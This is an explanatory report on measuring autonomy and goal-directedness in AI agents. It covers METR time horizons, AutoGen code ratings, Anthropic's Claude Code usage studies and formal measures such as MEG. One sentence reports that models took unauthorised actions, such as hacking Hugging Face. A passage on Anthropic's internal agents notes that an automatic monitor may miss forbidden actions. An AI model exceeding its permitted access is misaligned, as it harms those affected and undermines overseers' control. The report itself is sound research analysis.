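With equal weights, the car scores 14 points and Claude scores 13. If generality counts for more than autonomy and efficacy combined, Claude scores higher. Anyone who publishes the score has to justify the weights, even equal ones, because they imply that one extra level of efficacy exactly makes up for one level less of generality.

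Adding the ratings also assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, but these scales are ordinal, so they only rank the levels. If the gap between levels 2 and 3 of generality were three times as large as the other gaps, Claude's total would rise by two points to 15, above the car's 14. Claude also ranks higher, even with the original ratings, if each agent's score is its lowest rating instead of the sum. Claude then scores 3 and the car scores 2.

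The dimensions can also overlap. Bent notes that they affect one another, since a system with a better memory can usually pursue more complex goals. Lassiter and Bent list a "cognitive efficiency score" under both learning and goal-directed behaviour. The score is the computing work an agent does, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes) and tool calls, divided by the number of tasks it completes. A total that included this score under both headings would credit an efficient agent twice for the same saving, and it isn't clear that doing less computing work makes a system more of an agent.

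Bent says researchers can add dimensions to address the objection that five oversimplify complex systems. More dimensions would describe a system more fully, but they would also make it harder for one system to match or exceed another on every dimension, so the choice of weights would matter more.

Weights are easier to justify for a particular decision. An insurer worried about physical injuries has reason to weight efficacy heavily, which favours the car. A team testing a system before release has reason to emphasise generality, because a system that handles more kinds of task needs more kinds of test. The insurer and the testers could rank the two systems in opposite orders while agreeing on every fact in the profiles.

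## Measuring autonomy in AI agents at work

Most ratings on these scales and profiles come from a reviewer who reads about a system and picks a level. Researchers have also tried to measure autonomy from test results, program code and records of how people use agents. To compare their figures, it helps to distinguish three kinds of autonomy. Zheng and colleagues separate possible autonomy, which is what an agent can do unaided, from permitted autonomy, which is what it is allowed to do unaided. This report adds exercised autonomy, which is what the agent does unaided in use.

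Exercised autonomy can be lower than both, for example when someone asks a capable coding agent in Auto mode only short questions. It can also exceed permitted autonomy. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had taken unauthorised actions, such as hacking the startup Hugging Face, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

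### Possible autonomy: time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that an agent can complete without help, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts.

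METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software. It then ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. So an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has even odds on a four-hour task, odds of 2 to 1 on a two-hour task and 4 to 1 on a one-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% time horizon is one hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives both horizons for each model.

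The 2025 paper put the 50% horizon of the best models at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the estimates in January using more tasks, and expected to change its methods again to keep up with the models. The last estimate clearly within the range of its tasks was about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, METR said only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as calling this the upper end of what it can measure without new tasks. To find the point where an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails, and its hardest tasks are no longer hard enough.

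The hours in METR's horizon refer to how long a task takes a programmer, not how long an agent can work alone. A task that takes a programmer five hours counts as a five-hour task even if the agent finishes it in 20 minutes. No model gets help during the tests, so all are equally independent of the operator, and their horizons differ because of ability. A coding agent therefore has the same horizon whether its user normally runs it in Manual or Auto mode.

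The horizon is still evidence about possible autonomy, because an agent that completes a task in the tests does so unaided. But a 50% horizon is the length of task that the agent completes only half the time. If the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length (k = 1), an agent with a five-hour horizon reaches a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a person about three minutes. The real curve may be steeper or shallower, but a 50% horizon always overstates the length of task that a cautious user could hand over without checking the result.

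### Permitted autonomy in a program's code

An inspector can learn some of what a developer permits an agent to do by reading its code, without running the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for making agents out of language models. Three researchers read each application's code and rated five attributes as lower, middle or higher in autonomy.

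Two of the attributes, actions and environment, concern impact. An application's actions are at the lowest level if it can only converse, and at the highest if it can write and run any code. Its environment is at the highest level if that code runs directly on the user's computer and can reach the internet, and lower if the code runs in a container, a sealed-off part of the machine. The other three attributes concern oversight: whether the developer has fixed the order in which agents interact, when the agents consult a person, and whether anyone can see what the agents are doing.

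Much of the scoring relies on specific settings, such as AutoGen's `human_input_mode`. `ALWAYS` makes an agent ask for input after every step, `TERMINATE` lets it continue until someone ends the run, and `NEVER` lets it run without waiting for a person. The table shows the number of applications at each level and the raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

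| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

The low kappa for actions looks worse than it probably was. If P is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, and C is the share that would agree by chance, then:

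kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Eight of the ten applications received the same level for actions. If each rater used the levels in those proportions, two raters would agree by chance 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a kappa of 0.30 would correspond to actual agreement of about 78%. For orchestration, the same calculation gives chance agreement of 38% and actual agreement of about 80%. The raters may have agreed about equally often on both, but more of their agreement on actions could be due to chance, because most of the applications can do nearly anything. Cihon and colleagues also report that actions are difficult to assess because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks alongside AutoGen.

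The ratings for human involvement are harder to interpret than one would expect from their kappa. According to Cihon and colleagues, the applications Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one agent that requires a person, while the agents that carry out the work do not. They rated Dream Team at the highest level of autonomy and GraphRAG at the lowest, perhaps because the person is a fallback in Dream Team and the main source of input in GraphRAG. They also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after each mouse click, and they suspect the answer depends on what the approved actions are.

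Reading code takes few resources and carries no risk that an agent will do damage during the test. Defaults matter, since most developers kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, although one application repeatedly overrode the default of running code in a container. But reading code can't detect behaviour that appears only when an agent runs. For products such as Claude Code, which offers both Manual mode and Auto mode, an inspector would also have to read each user's settings.

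### What developers document

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, plus corrections from the few companies that sent any. They didn't test how the agents behave, so their entries on autonomy mostly describe what developers say their products allow.

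To get into the index, an agent had to reach at least level 2 on Feng's five-level scale of user roles, where the user and agent plan and carry out work together. It also had to be capable of at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents cover a range of levels:

- Chat assistants mostly work at levels 1 to 3, carrying out one set of actions and then waiting for the user. The same product can also have a research mode at levels 3 to 5.
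- Browser agents, which click and type on web pages, work at levels 4 and 5. Two of the five give the user no way to take part while a task is running.
- Business agents are at level 1 or 2 while someone is designing them, but often at levels 3 to 5 afterwards, when an event such as a new email can start them with nobody involved.

A single autonomy level would be misleading for many of these products. HubSpot's business agents, for instance, require approval for actions by default, but a customer can set up an agent that starts automatically and acts in the background without approval.

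The index also records user controls, which matter to a user more directly than an agent's autonomy level. Command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as file edits, while browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments. Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four act autonomously but have no documented way to do this, though they may still have one, because Staufer and colleagues recorded only public information. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 agents have frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

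### What users permit

Users choose among the options that developers set. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from two sources to find out how much independence people give agents. One source was Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions because it is Anthropic's own product. The other was Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. The researchers could examine single tool calls from thousands of API customers but had no reliable way to link them into sessions. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves.

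Among people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning that the user approved nothing by hand. This rose to over 40% among those with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from when Claude starts until it finishes, has a question or is interrupted.

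Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures are separate averages, so they don't show that the people who auto-approve are also the ones who interrupt. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also have had harder tasks that needed more correction.

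It is also uncertain whether experience makes people more trusting. Those who dislike giving an agent freedom may stop using it long before their 750th session, leaving users who auto-approved more from the start. Part of the change may also come from people finding the setting, because Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. Interactive terminal sessions now start in Auto mode, so a new survey would partly measure how many users switch it off.

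### How long Claude Code works

Anthropic measured exercised autonomy by how long each turn lasted. The median was around 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell to about 42 minutes, the figure Anthropic compares with METR's. Anthropic suggests that the fall may be due to a rapid influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

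Turn length is a rough guide to an agent's independence. A faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn, and so can an agent that divides a job among several copies of itself. Slow tests make a turn longer, even though the agent does nothing while it waits. For reasons like these, Anthropic calls the measure an imperfect proxy.

The growth was smooth, with no sharp jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause, and suggests that regular users were building trust and attempting more ambitious work. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because people may take weeks to switch models or discover what a new one can do. The published line is also a seven-day average, which would spread any sudden jump over a week.

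Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude classified the tasks by difficulty and success. Interventions per step may not have fallen by the same 39%, because session length may also have changed. Anthropic makes Claude Code, so its employees are not typical users.

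Anthropic infers from these results that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people allow them. It points to METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, far longer than the 42-minute turns. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. If Claude can do a programmer's five-hour task in 40 minutes, a 42-minute turn may already use all the ability that METR measured.

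Reliability also complicates the comparison, because a user who interrupts after ten minutes, or who never assigns a five-hour task, may be reacting sensibly to a 50% chance of failure. The drop in interventions, combined with improved results, is stronger evidence of an overhang, but it comes only from Anthropic's staff.

### When Claude stops to ask

An agent can also reduce its own exercised autonomy by asking for clarification. Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often asked in order to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). Other reasons included vague requests (13%) and missing passwords or access (12%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and in 17% of cases because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

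When an agent pauses to ask a question, its turns get shorter and a person takes part more often. On either measure, an agent that guesses when it should ask will look more autonomous than a careful one. Anthropic regards asking questions as a useful safety property and trains Claude to do it, although Anthropic can't tell whether Claude stops at the right moments.

### Risk and independence on the API

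Claude rated nearly a million tool calls made through the API for autonomy and risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10. A higher autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be operating more independently rather than following explicit instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular checks that a computer system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
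| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Fixes to web applications in public use | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieval of patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |

The system checks have one of the highest autonomy scores of any group, although ordinary monitoring software has done similar work for decades. A simple routine, like the thermostat, can run with nobody involved. Individual scores mean little because Claude assigned them using its general judgement rather than fixed criteria. Anthropic recommends using them only for comparisons.

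About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step of a long job is impractical.

These figures for human involvement are probably too high, because when the researchers checked Claude's classifications, it sometimes found a person where there was none but was nearly always right when it found nobody. The figures may also miss some involvement, since a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest calls seem to have been security tests, and some of the trades may have been simulated. Software engineering accounts for nearly half the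 calls, partly because coding agents make many calls per job.

Anthropic has an interest in how people read these results, because it sells Claude and uses the study to argue that rules requiring human approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It published many of the study's limitations, but only Anthropic can see most of the data, so outsiders can't rerun the classifications on the original sessions. Customers can collect some comparable records of their own. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, combined usage data from Claude Code with productivity measures from GitHub.

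### Who makes the decisions

Turn length does not show who decided what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied this in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or to the user. It separated planning decisions, such as what to build and when it is finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change.

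On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A user who types "fix the failing tests", for example, has decided what to do, and Claude then decides which files to read and what code to write. This fits the earlier point that a coding agent has some independence from its operator but probably none in its goals. Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions, though these may have been choices about how to carry out the user's request.

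The shares depend on how the classifier counts decisions. Choosing a database and choosing which command to run may each count as one, even if the first commits the user to years of work and the second makes no difference. If a user makes one decision and Claude makes nine, the percentages are the same whether the important decision was the user's or Claude's.

The study also counted Claude's actions after each prompt, which averaged about ten and sometimes exceeded 100. Claude averaged about eight actions when the user made most of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. It took 12 actions per prompt when the user seemed to be an expert at the task and five when the user seemed to be a novice. This difference remained when the researchers controlled for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model.

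Claude isn't obviously more autonomous with experts. In the February study, Anthropic described an agent with minimal autonomy as one that does exactly what it is explicitly asked to do. An expert's precise instructions may keep Claude busy for 12 actions while leaving it little to decide, whereas a novice's vague prompt may lead to only five actions but leave almost everything open. The number of actions measures how much work a prompt sets off, but the share of decisions Claude makes is closer to what most people mean by independence.

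The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which a program starts Claude Code without a conversation. Anthropic says this is a substantial part of activity. Human involvement is probably lowest in these cases, so the study's averages probably understate how independently Claude Code works overall.

### Research work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale as running from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

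In August 2026, Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. None had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* notes that the evidence came from internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic's own Claude models did the rating, so they were in effect assessing Claude's contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that having AI systems evaluate AI work is risky and that there is no standard method.

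The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is still striking, but the scale is ordinal and the index counts only work that reaches AL4. The same rise could therefore reflect a modest reduction in human direction, if much of the work was already close to AL4 in February, or a much larger change, if most of it was far below.

The amount of human supervision is also hard to judge. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Raj and Mint both give these figures. An automatic check limits an agent's freedom but makes it only slightly less independent of human operators. The monitor may block so few decisions because agents rarely attempt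 anything forbidden, or because it misses some of what they do.

Outside evaluators have since had access to some of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at a related question, how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers still can't check most of the reasons for those conclusions. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

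### One coding agent on every measure

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix some failing tests. A programmer would need five hours, and the agent needs 30 minutes. The user approves 20 edits and commands along the way in Manual mode and none in Auto mode. The table applies the measures to both sessions.

| Measure | Kind of autonomy | Manual mode | Auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's time horizon | Possible | Unchanged | Unchanged |
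| Human-in-the-loop score from Cihon and colleagues | Permitted | Middle | Middle |
| Approval by hand | Permitted | 20 actions | None |
| Turn length | Exercised | Depends on whether the clock stops for approvals | 30 minutes |
| Share of execution decisions | Exercised | Mostly the agent's | Mostly the agent's |
| Epoch AI's automation scale | Exercised | AL3 or AL4 | AL4 |

The code-based score is the same in both modes. Its lowest level is for agents that always consult the user and its highest is for agents that never do. The agent fits neither level in either mode, because it reads files without asking even in Manual mode and may stop to ask a question in Auto mode. The share of decisions may not change much either, because a user who approves 20 of the agent's proposals without altering them has made few of the choices, although refusing any one would have changed the outcome.

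A new model could also raise one measure and lower another. If it did the same job in ten minutes instead of thirty and succeeded more often on longer tasks, its time horizon would rise while its turn length fell. If it also stopped halfway through to ask a sensible question, its longest turn would be even shorter.

None of the measures in the table records whether anyone is watching in Auto mode. One user might follow every command on the screen, ready to interrupt, while another goes to lunch. If nothing goes wrong, both sessions have a single 30-minute turn with no approvals or interruptions.

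## Formal measures of goal-directedness

Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system's pursuit of some outcome explains its behaviour. A coding agent that works for 30 minutes without interruption may be pursuing a goal, but the time alone doesn't show this, because a script that copies files can also run for 30 minutes. Researchers have tried to define goal-directedness precisely enough to calculate it, and most of their definitions build on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

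### The intentional stance

Dennett observed that people predict behaviour in different ways. From the physical stance, they use the laws of physics and what they know about a thing's physical make-up. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent. In his instructions for this stance, quoted in the essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the predictor works out which beliefs the thing ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs. People who play against a chess program take the intentional stance when they expect it to capture an undefended queen. The physical stance would also work in principle, but nobody could follow the electrical currents fast enough to choose a move.

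On Dennett's view, we may ascribe goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. The philosopher Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming it is rational. Whether it really has beliefs is a separate question. Wooldridge and Jennings's strong notion of agency rests on a similar test.

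Dennett allows the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. On this view, as Bennett writes in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise it. Bennett adds a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs, and a physiological account is unlikely to reveal anything that these episodes have in common and the rest of its behaviour lacks. Saying that the animal wants food does unify them. A simple thermostat has one kind of input and one switch, so a mechanical account already covers everything it does.

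### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice of stance into a statistical comparison. An observer who sees only a system's inputs and outputs can explain them by describing the system as a device or as an agent. A device is a rule that maps the inputs and outputs so far to the next output, or to a probability for each possible output. An agent is assumed to have a utility function and to mostly take the actions that maximise it.

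Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. They average over the possible values of ε instead of choosing one. The comparison has four steps:

1. Give every device and every utility function a starting weight.
2. Work out how probable the observed outputs are under each of them.
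3. Take the weighted average of these probabilities over all the devices, M(device), and over all the utility functions, M(agent).
4. Apply Bayes' rule, treating "agent" and "device" as equally likely at the start.

The result is:

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

The weights can favour short descriptions. In an idealised version with unlimited computing power, each extra bit in a description halves its weight. If a system's best description as an agent is ten bits shorter than its best description as a device, and both predict its behaviour equally well, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that it is an agent.

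Orseau and colleagues illustrate the idea with three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is too low, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network in the Go program AlphaGo is clearly better described as an agent. Described as a device, it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. The network can react to each position without searching ahead, so a system doesn't have to plan to count as an agent in this sense.

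They tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chooses each move based on its last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rules for responding to them, even without randomness. Described as an agent, the triangle is trying to reach one of the four balloons. The table shows how badly each kind of explanation predicted six paths. The figures are negative log probabilities in nats (like bits, but with natural logarithms), so lower is better.

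| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Changed target on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

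A difference of d nats means odds of eᵈ to 1, so the odds in favour of "agent" are about 940 to 1 for the straight path and 98,000 to 1 for the inefficient one. The odds are higher for the inefficient path, even though the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, because the balloon was hard to reach and a long path provides more evidence. The probability therefore measures how sure an observer should be that the system is an agent, and indicates little about how strongly or how well it pursues its goal.

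On the random path, both explanations did slightly worse than blind guessing, which gives each of the 100 moves a probability of one in four and so takes 100 × ln 4, or about 139 nats. The method still gave "device" a probability of 92%, because it compares only these two explanations and cannot show that neither explains the behaviour.

The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. The triangle that changed its target was classified as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals. With a fixed goal, the agent explanation had a loss of 92.14 nats, and the device explanation did much better. Similarly, the list of possible goals included only the balloons, so the triangle following the walls could not be explained as an agent that "wants to avoid walls". Orseau and colleagues argue that a simple reactive rule ("when there is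 a wall in front, turn right") removes the appearance of purpose. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare the two descriptions.

The idealised version also makes it hard to tell agents from devices. A general enough list of devices includes a program that can take any utility function and work out the best actions. Any agent can therefore be described as a device, and that description is longer than its description as an agent by at most the length of this program, however complex the agent's behaviour. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to devices that take a long time to compute. But the computation agents need for planning is still not counted, so nearly everything may now look like an agent. To correct for this, they suggest penalising complex goals more heavily. Whether a borderline system counts as an agent could depend on these adjustments.

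Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that Orseau and colleagues tested only small gridworlds, and propose a ratio that is easier to calculate. One can generate a policy by picking it at random from all possible policies, or by picking a reward function at random and finding a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. The more a policy looks like the product of a reward function, the more goal-directed it is:

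G = P(policy | random reward function) / P(policy | random choice)

Xu and Rivera estimate this with a classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds of policy. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that a policy came from a reward function, G is 0.9/0.1, or 9. In randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions, the best clue was whether the policy ever stayed in place. Policies that kept moving and could reach many states scored higher. An observer doesn't need to guess the goal to use this measure, but it probably underrates policies with some goals, such as guarding a post.

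### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it measures how goal-directed a system is rather than how likely it is to be an agent. Under its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions better by assuming it optimises that function than by guessing at random.

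To make predictions from a utility function, one has to say how an agent with that function would behave, including an agent that isn't very good at it. MacDermott and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume as little as possible beyond what one knows. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a family of model agents, from hopeless to perfect, and the measure uses whichever of them predicts the real system best:

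MEG = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π* is one of the model agents, D is a decision with n options, and the sum covers all the system's decisions. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The first logarithm is the model's score for predicting a decision and the second is the score for guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The model agents for this goal go towards the cheese with probability

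e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the model mouse moves at random, and as β grows it gets the cheese more and more reliably. The model that best predicts the real mouse has β = ln 2, which gives exactly 80%. Its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, while guessing at random scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's goal-directedness. The same calculation works for other mice:

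| Chance of going towards the cheese | MEG in nats |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The scale isn't proportional to success. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time gets only 28% of the perfect mouse's score.

Being predictable isn't enough to score well. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time. An observer who had watched it for a minute could predict its moves perfectly, but assuming that it wants cheese predicts them no better than a coin toss, so it scores zero for that goal. By contrast, a clock scores well on the information-theoretic measure of autonomy simply because its own state determines what it does next.

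### Properties of the measure

MEG can't be less than zero, because random behaviour is always one of the models. Its maximum is the sum of log n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision, and a system reaches this maximum if it follows the only optimal policy. The maximum is 0.69 nats for one choice between two options and 69 nats for a hundred such choices. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and there are more opportunities to collect evidence in a bigger task. Scores from long and short tasks therefore aren't directly comparable.

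Multiplying the utility function by a nonzero number or adding a constant to it doesn't change MEG. This is desirable because a mouse that values cheese at +2 and missing it at −2 has the same preferences as one that values them at +1 and −1. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would improve the average prediction score for a mouse that always gets the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018. MEG uses the best β, which halves when the utilities double, so the model's predictions stay the same.

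A system also scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. If the cheese is behind glass, a mouse that always walks towards it scores zero for getting the cheese, because all its policies do equally badly. It could still score above zero for getting close to the cheese.

Oddly, the table also gives the mouse that always avoids the cheese the same high score as the one that always finds it. This is because β can be negative, which describes an agent that makes utility as low as possible. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result on the grounds that they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's performance is an accident, and a mouse that never reaches the cheese, even by accident, is presumably avoiding it. They add that anyone who objects can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance, which would give the avoiding mouse −0.69.

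### When nobody knows the goal

MEG can also measure goal-directedness towards an unknown goal. The observer specifies a class of utility functions instead of just one, and takes the highest score in the class. If all that matters is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three functions: one that ranks getting the cheese higher, one that ranks it lower and one that ranks both outcomes equally. The 80% mouse scores 0.19 for each of the first two, so its score for an unknown goal is also 0.19.

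The observer still has to choose which outcomes the goal could be about. For an agent that follows instructions, these should include the instruction. A coding agent that adds and deletes functions on request would look aimless to someone who only counted functions, but not to someone who checked whether the result matched the request. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be a mistake. With a broad enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy is perfectly directed towards its own actions, since some function always rewards doing exactly what it does. A better target for a coding agent would be something its text can affect, such as whether the tests pass.

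An observer can sometimes detect goal-directedness before the final outcome. If a mouse's moves can affect whether it gets the cheese only through the state of the grid when it stops, then the mouse is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the cheese. Likewise, suppose an agent can affect an outcome next week only through what it brings about tomorrow. If it pursues that outcome, it must also measurably pursue something tomorrow.

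For a known goal, the computer finds the score by adjusting β step by step. It starts with a guess, then raises β if the real system gets more utility than a model agent with that β would, and lowers β if the system gets less. The 80% mouse averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so β settles at ln 2, where the model agent also averages 0.6. For an unknown goal, the computer also adjusts a neural network that represents the utility function. This search can miss the best utility function, so it guarantees only a lower bound on the score.

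### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. A wind sometimes blows it an extra square upwards. The system's reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

One experiment tested policies that normally make the best move but sometimes move at random. As the chance of a random move rose from 10% to 50%, MEG for the known goal fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and MEG for an unknown goal fell from 26.1 to 2.9. At 90%, both were below 0.1. The large gap between the two values at 10% is surprising, since the policy still made the best move nearly all the time. It is probably because the model agents make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas the tested policy was as likely to move at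 random beside the cliff as anywhere else. The search for an unknown goal could find a utility function that penalized those mistakes less.

The other experiment widened the goal from one square to as many as four and tested an optimal policy for each:

| Goal squares | Known goal | Unknown goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

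MacDermott and colleagues say that the known-goal score decreases as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The score falls up to three goal squares, then rises slightly. The unknown-goal score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks strongly directed towards those squares alone. The unknown-goal score for one square should be at least 37.8 if the neural network can represent the true reward, but it was 34.3, probably because the search found a good utility function but not the best one.

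These experiments are small, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be impractical for large systems. It also requires access to the environment, because researchers have to run other policies there and can't rely on records of the system alone. The score covers only the situations the system encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ on the first move and then spend their time in different parts of the grid.

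A comment on *Grokking the intentional stance* suggests a stricter requirement: a description in terms of goals should predict what the system does in new situations as well as fit what it has already done. For example, if a mouse wants cheese, it should go to the new location when the cheese is moved.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if it learned that its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers were more price-sensitive. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

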